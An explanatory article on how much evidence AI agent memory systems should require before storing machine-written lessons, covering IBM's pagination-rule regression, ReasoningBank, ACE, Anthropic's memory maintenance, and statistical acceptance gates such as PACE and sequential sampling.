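# Evidence thresholds for accepting AI-generated guidance

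## What it means to accept a machine-written lesson

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Many agents now also keep a written memory. When a task ends, a model reads the record of the run and writes a short lesson, which the agent reads before later runs. Researchers also call these lessons tips, guidelines, insights or skills. The underlying model does not change. What the system learns this way is stored as text, so the agent keeps reading a bad lesson until something removes it. An acceptance gate is the rule for deciding whether to keep a proposed lesson, and the evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence required to accept it.

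IBM has put a memory of this kind into two products, the CUGA agent and the watsonx Orchestrate platform. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose in that work, including one caused by a lesson about pagination. Online services usually return a long list one page at a time, so a program has to keep requesting pages until it has everything. Many runs had produced the same advice on when to stop, "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." A short page is normally the last one, but an agent can only recognize a short page if it knows the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, while the service's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page of 5 items and missed every later page. It therefore failed a task that it had passed without the lesson. A failure on a task that the system handled correctly before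 a change is called a regression.

The tasks came from AppWorld, a test environment that simulates nine everyday applications and automatically checks whether each task was completed correctly. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training agents for multi-step tasks, reprints some of AppWorld's documentation, which lists a default page limit of 5 and a maximum of 20 for one music function. The agent may have confused the two numbers, though Jayaram and colleagues do not explain where the 20 came from.

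They repaired the lesson by hand, changing it to "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty." Suppose a user has twelve playlists, returned in pages of five. The old rule, which assumed pages of 20, stops after the first five playlists. The new loop collects all twelve in three requests and stops when a fourth returns nothing. The extra request removes the need to guess the page size. The technique was not obscure, since *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) prints a starter playbook for AppWorld agents that includes such a loop.

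After the repair, the task recovered, and completion among the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The percentages fit a tier of 63 tasks, so the rise is four tasks, from 42 to 46. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise, and they saw roughly 32 of 168 tasks change between pass and fail across identical runs of one model. The rise therefore proves very little. Even the recovery of the one task would be weak evidence on its own. The diagnosis is convincing because anyone can follow the mechanism from the wrong number to the missing pages.

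### From a run to a rule

Several models or people can handle a lesson before it does any good or harm, but in the IBM study one model ran the tasks, wrote the lessons, merged them and then followed them. The study used no separate teacher model and no human labelling.

To produce a lesson, the model reads the full record of a run and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently. The benchmark, not the model, decides whether the run counts as a success. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pipeline from the same IBM group that can also split a run into subtasks, such as logging in, fetching a list and processing it, and write two to four lessons for each. Splitting runs this way is meant to let lessons transfer between tasks, since fetching pages of songs and fetching pages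 of phone alarms call for much the same procedure. A mistake about one list can also carry over to another.

Lessons can be checked before they enter the memory. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) requires every claim its lesson-writing model makes to follow from evidence in the recorded runs and add something to the official documentation. It also asks the model to record end-of-pagination behaviour, among other things. It is doubtful that these instructions would have stopped the IBM lesson. The lesson contains no number to check, and evidence from a run in which the agent had set its own page limit would have supported it.

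Dozens of runs produce near-copies of the same advice, so the next step is to merge them. The software groups similar lessons, and a model combines those that amount to the same instruction. In one IBM experiment, 147 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons, which merging reduced to 191. Each merged lesson carries a support count, the number of original lessons that went into it. When two lessons conflict, the pipeline that Fang and colleagues built gives priority to the one from a successful run. Merging can also create a claim that no single run contained. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes a gate that checks, before the new text is stored, whether the evidence supports its full meaning. The paper's test material includes memories whose premises each look plausible but whose stated relation has no support.

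Storing a lesson adds labels to its text that give its category, its source task, and usually a trigger, or scope condition, that describes when the lesson applies. *SoK*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an applicability condition in its definition of a skill, on the grounds that a procedure without one contains nothing to indicate when it should be used. Most proposals for testing lessons place the test just before permanent storage. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the agent the lesson temporarily, run the agent on test tasks with and without it, and only then store, narrow or discard the lesson.

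At the start of a new task, retrieval selects the lessons that the agent will see. IBM's retrieval mode always includes lessons with a support count of three or more and adds others whose source task resembles the current one. Unselected lessons stay in the store but have no effect on the task, so selection also works as a gate, and in this mode the support count controls it. The more often the runs had produced a piece of advice, the more tasks it reached. This works well when the advice is good but poorly when it is bad, as with the pagination rule.

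Finally, the agent reads the selected lessons in its prompt and acts. A gate can still operate after this point by withdrawing lessons that go wrong in use. Tang and colleagues record violations for each stored lesson and stop retrieving any lesson whose violations exceed a limit. Jiang and colleagues describe a seven-stage life cycle that starts with discovery and ends with monitoring, revision and retirement. IBM's pipeline had no way to mark a lesson as contradicted, stale or harmful. Its builders now call a signal of correctness or recency the most important missing component, and write that they would not run an unattended memory without one.

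### Two errors and how to measure them

A gate makes a false acceptance when it keeps a lesson that brings no improvement or does harm, and a false rejection when it discards a lesson that would have helped. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls an accepted change false if accuracy on a separate set of tasks fails to rise, and harmful if it falls. The pagination lesson is hard to classify because it broke one task but may have helped on others, and nobody has published its separate effect. The repair was small, so discarding all advice on pagination because of that one task could well have been a false rejection.

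A paired comparison tests whether a lesson helps by giving the same tasks to the candidate, which is the agent with the lesson added, and the incumbent, which is the agent without it. If the tasks were different, one batch could be easier. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into wins (only the candidate succeeds), regressions (only the incumbent succeeds) and ties. Ties don't show which agent is better. The average score can hide regressions. With nine wins and eight regressions, the candidate's score is only one task higher, but it fails eight tasks that the incumbent completed.

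If the pagination lesson made no difference, each task on which the two agents differ would be like a coin toss. A fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses 36% of the time, so five wins and three regressions on eight such tasks are weak evidence that the lesson helps. Eight wins would happen by chance once in 256 trials. The significance level, written alpha, is the highest probability the test allows of accepting a lesson that brings no improvement. At the customary 5%, accepting the lesson requires at least seven wins on the eight tasks.

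That protects against false acceptance but not against false rejection. Suppose the repaired pagination lesson is good enough that the candidate wins 70% of the tasks on which the two differ. The candidate will still win seven or more out of eight only about 26% of the time. This figure is the test's power, the probability of accepting a lesson that brings an improvement of a stated size. With 40 differing tasks, the bar is 26 wins and the power rises to about 81%. A designer can choose alpha directly, but raising power requires more test tasks. ZayxShawn proves a guarantee for the *PACE* gate that covers alpha for each decision, and notes that it does not cover power.

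Pairing cancels differences in task difficulty, but not the agent's own inconsistency. If about 32 of 168 tasks flip between identical runs, a comparison of two identical agents would show about 32 wins and regressions combined. A lesson that breaks one pagination task adds just one regression, which no test of this size could detect, but a person who reads the failed run has a fair chance of spotting the problem.

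The test tasks should also be fresh, meaning that they played no part in writing, choosing or revising the lesson. IBM's most quotable repair result fails this requirement, since the task that recovered is the one that prompted the new wording. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) draws a new batch each round, separate from the examples that suggested the edit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that a test's stated alpha holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, and that picking the best of several candidates beforehand voids it. If ten useless wordings of a pagination rule each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

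### True, frequent, helpful, harmless

When someone says there is good evidence for a lesson, they could mean that it is true, that it recurs, that it helps on average, or that it does no harm elsewhere. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless as evidence for another.

Documentation or a direct experiment can often settle whether a lesson is true. The original pagination rule is true for an agent that knows the page limit, but it failed to say when it applies. The outcome of a single run is weak evidence, because runs succeed and fail partly by luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how such luck affects later choices, using 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log that showed which was more reliable. A model wrote a lesson from a scripted run that had used the better tool and failed by chance.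 A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run. On average, it picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when it had read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Results varied widely between models. The unlucky failure affected the later choices of six models, while for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the study could bound the effect below 10 percentage points. The choices were artificial, and the study does not estimate how often real agents face this situation. Success can also mislead, because a correct result can conceal faulty reasoning. For this reason, the memory system in *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons as well as failures.

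Of the four, a support count establishes only recurrence, because it rises whenever a model writes the same advice again and doesn't fall when the advice fails. Agreement among many sources would be evidence of truth if their errors were independent, but here one model wrote every lesson, and a model that tends to use the wrong page limit can do so in run after run. Jayaram and colleagues had expected that a lesson produced by many runs would be safe to trust, but after the pagination failure they summarized the result as "support measures recurrence, not correctness."

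Low support does not mean a lesson is bad either. Of IBM's 191 merged lessons, 144 had a support of one, yet the full set worked far better for that model than a summary of twelve rules. Frequent lessons do indicate that a problem is common. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a run of 500 tasks produced 142 confirmed failures, and 115 of them (81%) resembled at least one later failure, although the agent had been adapting in between. An agent can therefore keep writing lessons about a weakness without overcoming it. The figure does not prove the lessons useless, because software judged the resemblance from the error descriptions and there was no comparison run without lessons.

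A paired comparison on fresh cases can support the claim that a lesson helps on average, provided the cases resemble future work. Whether a lesson helps is separate from whether it is true, since a true lesson won't improve an agent that already behaves that way, and a lesson with a mistaken explanation can still prompt the right action.

Showing that a lesson does no harm elsewhere requires different test tasks. Some should be tasks the agent already solves, and others should resemble the tasks the lesson was meant for but fall outside its scope. Tang and colleagues found that many otherwise useful lessons did damage on tasks of the second kind. Harmlessness is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires evidence that something does not happen. Even if a lesson breaks none of 60 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper bound on its breakage rate is about 5%. IBM's lesson,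 as originally worded, is already known to have done harm on at least one task. It was frequent and was true under a condition that it left out, but its average effect is unknown.

People disagree about how much of this evidence a gate should require. One position is to store lessons first and correct them later; its supporters expect most lessons to be useful and errors to be noticed. Another is to require a statistical test before storage. A third, taken from software engineering, is to release a lesson to a small share of tasks and withdraw it quickly if the measurements worsen. Practice in clinical decision support suggests requiring stronger evidence for riskier advice, so that advice that could injure someone faces a higher bar than advice about playlists. Under decision theory, the threshold would depend on how harmful false acceptance and false rejection are. Much of the disagreement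 is over five questions: how often untested lessons are useless or harmful, whether a gain on test cases carries over to later use, whether the permitted error rate should apply to each lesson or to the whole stream of them, how far to trust the model or person who judges the results, and which harms both the gate and later monitoring miss.

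## The case for storing lessons first and correcting them later

A system with a low entry bar stores nearly every lesson a model writes and deals with the bad ones later. An example from IBM's watsonx Orchestrate platform shows how this can help. An assistant had to file an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format the claims software did not support. It tried to submit the claim before converting the file and ended up calling the submission tool twice. A model then used that run to write a lesson saying that unsupported receipts should be converted before submission. When another employee's claim came with a TIFF receipt, the assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file and submitted once. Jayaram and colleagues note that repeated submissions in finance or insurance can create duplicate claims. They offer the episode only as an illustration, since the two tasks differed.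 But the lesson came from a single run, so a system that required repeated evidence would not have had it available for the second claim.

Supporters of this approach argue that rare lessons like this one provide much of a memory's value and that a capable model can ignore poor advice. They add that testing takes a lot of resources and that later maintenance will remove the mistakes.

### How ReasoningBank, ACE and ExpeL handle lessons

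*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the memory system with the lowest threshold, built for agents that browse the web and repair software. After each task, the model that did the work judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three lessons, which are strategies to repeat after a success or mistakes to avoid after a failure. The software stores the lessons and never merges, votes on or deletes any of them. For a new task, it adds the lessons from the most similar past task to the prompt and tells the agent to discuss at each step whether to use each one.

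On 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, this memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.7% when the store accepted lessons from both successful and failed runs, but 46.5% under a stricter rule that accepted only lessons from runs judged successful. The difference is six tasks, so it is weak evidence against the stricter rule. Ouyang and colleagues left out pruning to measure what the lessons contribute by themselves.

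*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system that tracks how its lessons perform. Its memory is a playbook of separate entries, each with separate counts of how often the agent marked it helpful and harmful while working. A model then reads the run and extracts lessons, and another model call turns them into new entries. Ordinary code adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. ACE can prune after every addition or wait until the playbook is too long for the prompt.

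ACE edits memory entries one at a time because an earlier system, which had a model rewrite the whole memory at each step, sometimes destroyed it. In one AppWorld run, a single rewrite shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

*ExpeL* (2023) describes an older agent that draws general insights from its experience on training tasks. According to Jayaram and colleagues, the agent's model can add an insight, edit it, or vote it up or down, and the system deletes an insight when its importance count reaches zero. Unlike IBM's support count, this count can fall when the model decides that an insight is bad. But the count still reflects a model's opinion, which may be wrong in the same way as the insight.

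### What the rare lessons contribute

IBM's AppWorld study gives the most direct evidence on whether to keep rare lessons. Jayaram and colleagues first asked the model to condense its lessons into a small set of highly relevant rules, as a person probably would. It produced twelve rules that read well. The researchers then compared these rules with larger sets on the same 168 test tasks. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

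| Lessons given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Completion rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 134 |
| Summary of 12 rules | 82.7% | 139 |
| 19 lessons | 83.9% | 141 |
| 47 lessons with a support count of at least two | 85.7% | 144 |
| All 191 lessons | 89.3% | 150 |

The full set gained 9.5 points and the summary 2.9, a gap of eleven tasks. Jayaram and colleagues credit the difference to the 144 lessons that the model derived only once, which a summarizer discards because each looks unimportant. But adding those 144 to the 47 recurring lessons in the table's fourth row gained six tasks. The 47 recurring lessons alone beat the summary by the other five, which rarity can't explain. Perhaps the summary lost useful detail even from the common lessons.

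Six tasks is a small difference in a test this noisy. If each of the 32 or so tasks that changed outcome between identical DeepSeek runs were a coin toss, two identical agents would differ by six or more tasks 38% of the time, by eleven or more about 5% of the time, and by sixteen or more less than 1% of the time. The coin-toss model may overstate the swings, since IBM saw the total barely move, but it suggests that IBM's five-task cutoff for noise is lenient. The advantage of all the lessons over none is unlikely to be luck, especially as completion also rose from 60.4% to 72.9% on a harder set of 417 tasks. The advantage over the summary is probably real, but this comparison can't establish that the one-off lessons helped.

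A second experiment gives stronger evidence for keeping the less frequent lessons. IBM ran its CUGA agent with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, twice in each condition. The agent averaged 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with the 29 lessons that had a support count of three or more, and 93.2% with all 164 lessons. The last result is about eight tasks better than with the 29. The worse of the two full-memory runs scored 92.9%, while the better run with the smaller set scored 89.3%. Two runs per condition is a small sample, but the less frequent lessons seem to account for nearly all of the gain.

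The weaker model gpt-oss-120b showed a different pattern, completing 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and 55.4% with about 29 lessons selected for each task. A weak model may plausibly struggle to use a long list, but the gap is seven tasks, and the higher score averages two runs while the lower comes from one. IBM had already used the development tasks to produce lessons, and it picked the winning setting by comparing four on the test tasks, so the winning score is probably inflated. ACE scored 54.8% when IBM ran it with the same model and the entire playbook, though with a different prompt.

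This selection problem doesn't affect DeepSeek's 89.3%, because IBM had decided before any test run to try giving each model all of its lessons. None of the five models tested this way finished below its baseline. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2%, GLM-5 stayed at 87.5%, and Gemma-4-31B gained 1.2 points. gpt-oss-120b gained 11.3 points, more than DeepSeek did. This is the study's strongest evidence for a low bar, since nobody had checked whether these lessons helped before including them. But these results are averages, which can rise even when individual lessons break tasks, as the pagination lesson did.

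An agent's memory can store every lesson but show the agent only a few at a time. With Ouyang and colleagues' system, success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% when the agent read lessons from one past task to 44.4% when it read lessons from four, compared with 39.0% with no memory. IBM advises keeping every lesson and selecting among them at the moment of use. The selection rule then has to screen out unhelpful lessons in place of a gate, but a rule based on similarity or frequency doesn't measure whether a lesson helps.

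### Can the agent ignore bad advice?

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do well with long and detailed instructions and "can distill relevance autonomously." They tested ACE's tolerance for bad lessons on FiNER, which involves labelling items in financial documents. The model scored 70.7% without a playbook and 78.3% with one. When they told the lesson-writing model to produce harmful advice at every tenth step, the score was 77.0%, and at every fifth step it was 76.1%. It fell below the score without a playbook, to 66.7%, only when they did this at every step.

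So a playbook can still be useful with a fair amount of bad advice in it. It is less clear whether the model ignored the bad advice, because the good entries may have outweighed the harm. Mistakes also do less damage in labelling, where a bad entry produces some wrong labels, than in tasks where it could lead a model to submit an expense claim twice.

The sabotage experiment also gave the lesson-writing model the correct answers for the unsabotaged steps. When ACE learned during the test itself, without correct answers, its FiNER score fell to 67.3%, worse than with no playbook. On a second financial task, which required calculations, it gained 11 points under the same conditions. On AppWorld, losing the answers made little difference because the agent could already learn much about what had worked by running its code. ACE averaged 57.2% without the answers and 59.4% with them, compared with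 42.4% for the plain agent. Accepting lessons on little evidence therefore looks much safer where mistakes produce visible errors.

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested models' ability to ignore memories. It gave models 1,500 questions about health, coding and general matters, along with remembered statements. Each statement had a label for how much it should affect the answer: not at all, in a limited way, or decisively. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, gave at least one statement too much influence in 53% of its responses. Six other large models did so in 65% to 73%. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in only 50%, but it gave statements too little influence in 62% of responses, so it seems to have been less responsive to memory in general.

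These figures don't apply directly to agent lessons, because most of the statements were background information for a question, the models answered without extended reasoning, and misusing one statement among several was enough to count against a response. Even so, the figures make it unsafe to assume that a strong model will distinguish good advice from bad when its prompt contains both.

### Testing costs money, and so does reading

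The argument that storing lessons first uses fewer tokens rests on a comparison between ACE and GEPA, which improves an agent's instructions by proposing new versions and testing them on a separate set of tasks. On AppWorld, GEPA processed 204 million input tokens while learning, including 139 million to test candidate prompts. ACE processed 39 million in total and scored higher in the main experiments, at 59.4% against 46.4%. However, the two methods differ in far more than testing, since GEPA looks for one good prompt and ACE accumulates many entries. Zhang and colleagues also measured ACE's token use with a single pass through the training tasks, while their main results allowed up to five.

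A stored lesson also uses tokens every time an agent reads it. ACE's longer playbook took 366,000 input tokens per test task, compared with 169,000 for GEPA's prompt. After about 830 tasks, this difference cancels out the 165 million tokens that ACE saved during learning. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which delays the break-even point in cost. In one test, this caching cut ACE's input bill by 82.6%. IBM found that the full set of 191 lessons raised DeepSeek's token use per task by 78%, while the 47 recurring lessons raised it by 27%. For a memory that serves many thousands of tasks, removing useless lessons could save enough to pay for a good deal of testing, even if none of those lessons did any harm.

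### Does later correction catch the errors?

Anthropic sells a maintenance process of this kind for agents built on its Claude models. The product's documentation, *Dreams*, describes a "dream" as a job in which a model reads an existing memory and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new memory. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new version and discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first, in which case a person must accept the changes before they take effect.

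Anthropic still labels the feature a research preview, and there is little public evidence for it. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. The announcement omits the number of tasks and the details of the comparison, and it does not separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of correcting. Preferring the latest value makes sense for facts that change, such as where a team keeps its files, but it is a poor way to judge whether a procedure works, because a recent unlucky run may have produced a worse lesson than an older one.

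ACE's results are no more conclusive about pruning. Its FiNER score was 78.6% with a playbook limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000. Pruning evidently did little damage, but there is no sign that it improved the playbook by removing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many bad entries the "harmful" counters caught, or how many tasks went wrong before they were caught.

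A counter can only catch a bad lesson if the agent realizes that the lesson misled it. The agent that followed IBM's pagination rule thought it had the complete list, so it had no reason to mark the rule as harmful. AppWorld's automatic checks exposed the failure, but most agents in ordinary use have nothing like them. Jayaram and colleagues warn that a weak model overloaded with lessons gives no error message and "just does worse." One wrong rule among 191 would also be considerably harder to notice than a bug that prevents an agent from saving any new lessons, and the team initially missed such a bug. Their early 50-task evaluation of CUGA found no significant effect of memory, and they discovered only afterwards that this was because the agent had been unable to save new lessons.

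IBM's team still recommends keeping all the lessons, but would not let such a memory run unattended without a signal of correctness or recency. A recency signal is easy to add because the software only has to record dates. A correctness signal requires finding out whether tasks go better with a lesson than without it. That involves much of the testing that a low threshold for storing lessons was supposed to avoid, and it happens after the lesson has had a chance to do harm.

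## The case for a statistical test before storage

If someone eventually has to check whether tasks go better with a lesson than without it, supporters of a statistical test propose doing so before the lesson enters the memory, when a mistake wastes only some test runs. They then have to decide how many runs are enough. Manufacturers have dealt with the same problem for about a century, because they often have to accept or refuse a whole shipment after examining a small part of it.

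### How factories decide how much to inspect

The Bell telephone system received parts in large lots, and checking every piece was often uneconomical. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) looked for the least inspection that would still protect the buyer. The buyer first chooses a tolerance, the share of defective pieces above which a lot is unsatisfactory. In their example, each lot contains 1,000 pieces and the tolerance is 5%. The inspector examines 130 pieces chosen at random and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. A lot with 5% defective pieces then has about a 10% chance of being accepted, which Dodge and Romig called the consumer's risk, and a worse lot has a smaller chance.

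A buyer would rather know what share of the accepted lots are bad. But that depends on how often the producer sends bad ones, and Dodge and Romig did not want their guarantee to rely on a producer's past record. Testing lessons at an alpha of 5% has the same limitation. It doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of the stored lessons are useless. If nearly all proposed lessons are useless, most of the stored ones may be too.

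The producer's risk is the chance of the opposite error, rejecting a lot whose quality is normal. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared several plans with the same 10% consumer's risk, for lots of 1,000 with a tolerance of 3% and a normal defect rate of 0.45%. Examining 75 pieces and allowing no defects will fail 28.7% of normal lots, while examining 170 and allowing two defects will fail only 4.2%. Both plans protect the buyer equally against a lot at the tolerance, though the first looks stricter. The first also takes more work, an average of 340 pieces per lot compared with 205, because inspectors then checked every piece in a failed lot.

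Both risks are points on the operating characteristic curve, which relates a lot's true quality to its chance of acceptance. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates one for a sample of 52 pieces with up to three defects allowed. A lot with 1% defective pieces passes 99.8% of the time. The chance falls to 73.9% at 5% defective, 22.3% at 10%, and 11.5% at 12%. Because the decline is gradual, this plan can hardly distinguish a lot that is slightly too bad from one that is just good enough. A steeper curve would separate them better but requires a larger sample.

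The same curve describes a gate for lessons, with a lesson's true effect in place of a lot's quality. Its height at zero effect is the chance of false acceptance, which alpha limits, and its height at a given improvement is the power. (In quality-control handbooks, including NIST's, alpha instead denotes the producer's risk.) False rejection does more harm here than it did at Bell. Inspectors there could rescue the good pieces from a failed lot, but nobody can inspect all the future uses of a rejected lesson and keep the good ones.

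### When a sample contains no failures

The simplest test is to try a lesson on some tasks and accept it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the lesson breaks a share p of all tasks. The chance that n randomly chosen tasks all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For that chance to be no higher than alpha, the number of tasks must be at least

n = ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p).

With alpha and p both at 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean trials. Jose (2023), who calls the formula the success run theorem, gives the same number. For a failure rate below 1%, the formula gives 298.07, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds up to 299. A run of 100 clean trials gives only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

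This 95% confidence means that a lesson that breaks 5% of tasks would survive 59 trials less than 5% of the time. The probability that a surviving lesson is safe also depends on how common dangerous lessons are, so it may not be 95%.

The formula applies only if there are no failures. The engineering website Accendo Reliability warns against adjusting the confidence level after one occurs. A tester may also be tempted to run extra tasks. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 tasks, and it is valid if the tester chooses it at the start. But a tester who plans for 59 tasks, sees a failure and then continues to 93 gives the lesson two ways to pass, so a lesson that breaks 5% of tasks would pass 7.5% of the time.

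The rule suits harms clearly caused by the lesson, such as a duplicate payment. It works badly for ordinary failed tasks because agents' results vary so much between identical runs. If half of the roughly 19% of tasks that flipped between IBM's identical runs went from pass to fail, nearly one task in ten would look like a breakage even with an empty lesson. An empty lesson would get through 59 such trials without an apparent breakage only about 0.3% of the time, so the test has to count improvements as well as regressions.

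### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed sample can be wasteful, because an inspector who finds bad pieces right at the start has little reason to examine the rest. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases only until the evidence is strong enough to decide. Wald had developed the theory to test military equipment during the Second World War.

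In an example of this test from Accendo Reliability, an inspector wants to distinguish good lots, with a 1% failure rate, from bad lots, with a 5% rate. The inspector accepts a 10% risk of refusing a good lot and a 20% risk of accepting a bad one. The calculation starts with a total of 1. A failure is five times as likely in a bad lot as in a good one, so each failure multiplies the total by 5. A clean unit is slightly less likely in a bad lot, so each one multiplies the total by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The inspector accepts the lot if the total falls to 0.22 and refuses it if the total reaches 8, limits that follow from the two chosen risks. The inspector can therefore accept a lot after 37 clean units in a row, or refuse it after two failures within the first 29 units.

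Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test when the true value is either of the two chosen values. The saving holds only on average, and deciding on a lot whose quality lies between those values can take a long time. Win-Vector's *Wald’s graphical sequential inspection procedure* uses simulations to show that Wald's method can also compare two processes through matched pairs.

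### How PACE bets on a lesson

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, applies this kind of test to changes that an agent makes to itself. It runs a paired comparison one task at a time, discards ties and keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each win for the candidate multiplies the total by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, as if half of the total were bet on the candidate each time. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the total reaches 20, which is 1 divided by an alpha of 5%, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

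Seven straight wins bring the total to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. Each loss halves the total, so a candidate with one loss needs ten wins overall, one with two losses needs eleven, and one with five needs sixteen.

These multipliers are likelihood ratios, like Wald's. A candidate that wins 75% of the untied pairs is 1.5 times as likely as a fair coin to win the next one, and half as likely to lose it. So the ideal stake on such a candidate is one half.

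Checking the results repeatedly would make an ordinary test unreliable. If a tester applied the customary 5% test after every untied pair and accepted the lesson the first time it passed, a lesson that made no difference would get through about 15% of the time within 40 pairs. PACE avoids this because the gambler's bet is fair. If the lesson makes no difference, each untied pair is a coin toss that leaves her with either 1.5 or 0.5 times her money, which averages out to what she had. No plan for when to stop can raise her average above the 1 she started with. If she stopped whenever she reached 20, and reached it more than 5% of the time, her average would be above 1, because 5% of 20 is 1 and she can never have less than nothing. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often she counts her money. This result is called Ville's inequality. Over 40 untied pairs, the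 exact chance is 3.6% for a lesson that makes no difference, and it is lower for a harmful one.

The proof assumes that a useless candidate has no better than an even chance on each untied pair, whatever happened before. This assumption is less likely to hold when the same tasks are reused to guide many rounds of changes. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of that reuse to experiment rather than proof.

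### What happened in the experiments

ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the models behind current agents. The changes were edits to a prompt rather than lessons added to a growing memory. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit, and the gate accepted or rejected it based on the same 40 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. ZayxShawn audited each decision on another 120 problems that the gate never used. For comparison, a "greedy" rule kept every edit that raised the score on the 40 problems.

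In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it would be a large and known improvement. Over five runs per model, the greedy rule accepted an average of 3.4 edits per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The audit labelled 42% and 30% of these edits false, respectively. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each run. The smaller model gained 57 percentage points under either rule. The larger one gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy rule, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that ZayxShawn does not claim the average difference is reliable.

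All ten of PACE's acceptances in this experiment were correct, but by the zero-failure formula, that result is compatible with a false share of up to 26% among its acceptances. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also accepted only the real improvement, so the experiment is stronger evidence for statistical testing in general than for PACE's betting method.

PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. The published procedure does not seem to explain this reduction, since it stops early only when it accepts an edit, and it accepted just one per run. The software may also have stopped testing candidates that could no longer be accepted. A candidate whose total is still 1 with seven problems left cannot reach the required 20, and skipping seven of 40 problems would reduce evaluations by about 18%.

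The second experiment had no planted improvement, and ZayxShawn sampled the models' answers with some randomness, as is usual for deployed agents. Each model had three runs. The greedy rule accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and the audit labelled 72% to 100% of them false. Across the three runs, PACE accepted one edit with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Further runs on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions showed the same contrast.

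*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a simulation where the true effects are known exactly. The simulated program adjusts the settings of a numerical solver. When it kept any change that did better on eight paired tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

There is good evidence that greedy acceptance lets in many useless changes, but weaker evidence that these changes do much damage. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle one lost 3.1, but with a spread of 7 points between runs, and the largest lost nothing even though the audit labelled all of its accepted edits false. Someone who favours storing lessons first could reasonably reply that a fair amount of useless advice does little harm to a capable model.

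### Small improvements usually fail the test

The planted improvement was very large. ZayxShawn also tried a milder version, worth about 18 points, and PACE captured 14 of them. But even 18 points is nearly twice what DeepSeek gained from all 191 of IBM's lessons together. A single lesson normally adds much less, and PACE is poor at detecting small gains.

The reason is that a win and a loss don't cancel out. Together they multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so a candidate that wins half of the untied pairs sees its total shrink. If it wins a share q of them, the total grows in the long run only when

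q × ln(1.5) + (1 − q) × ln(0.5) > 0.

This requires q to exceed ln(2)/ln(3), or about 63%. If 19% of task pairs are untied, as the IBM figures suggest, winning 63% of them corresponds to a gain of about five percentage points. A lesson that truly adds three points would be worthwhile, but its total would tend towards zero.

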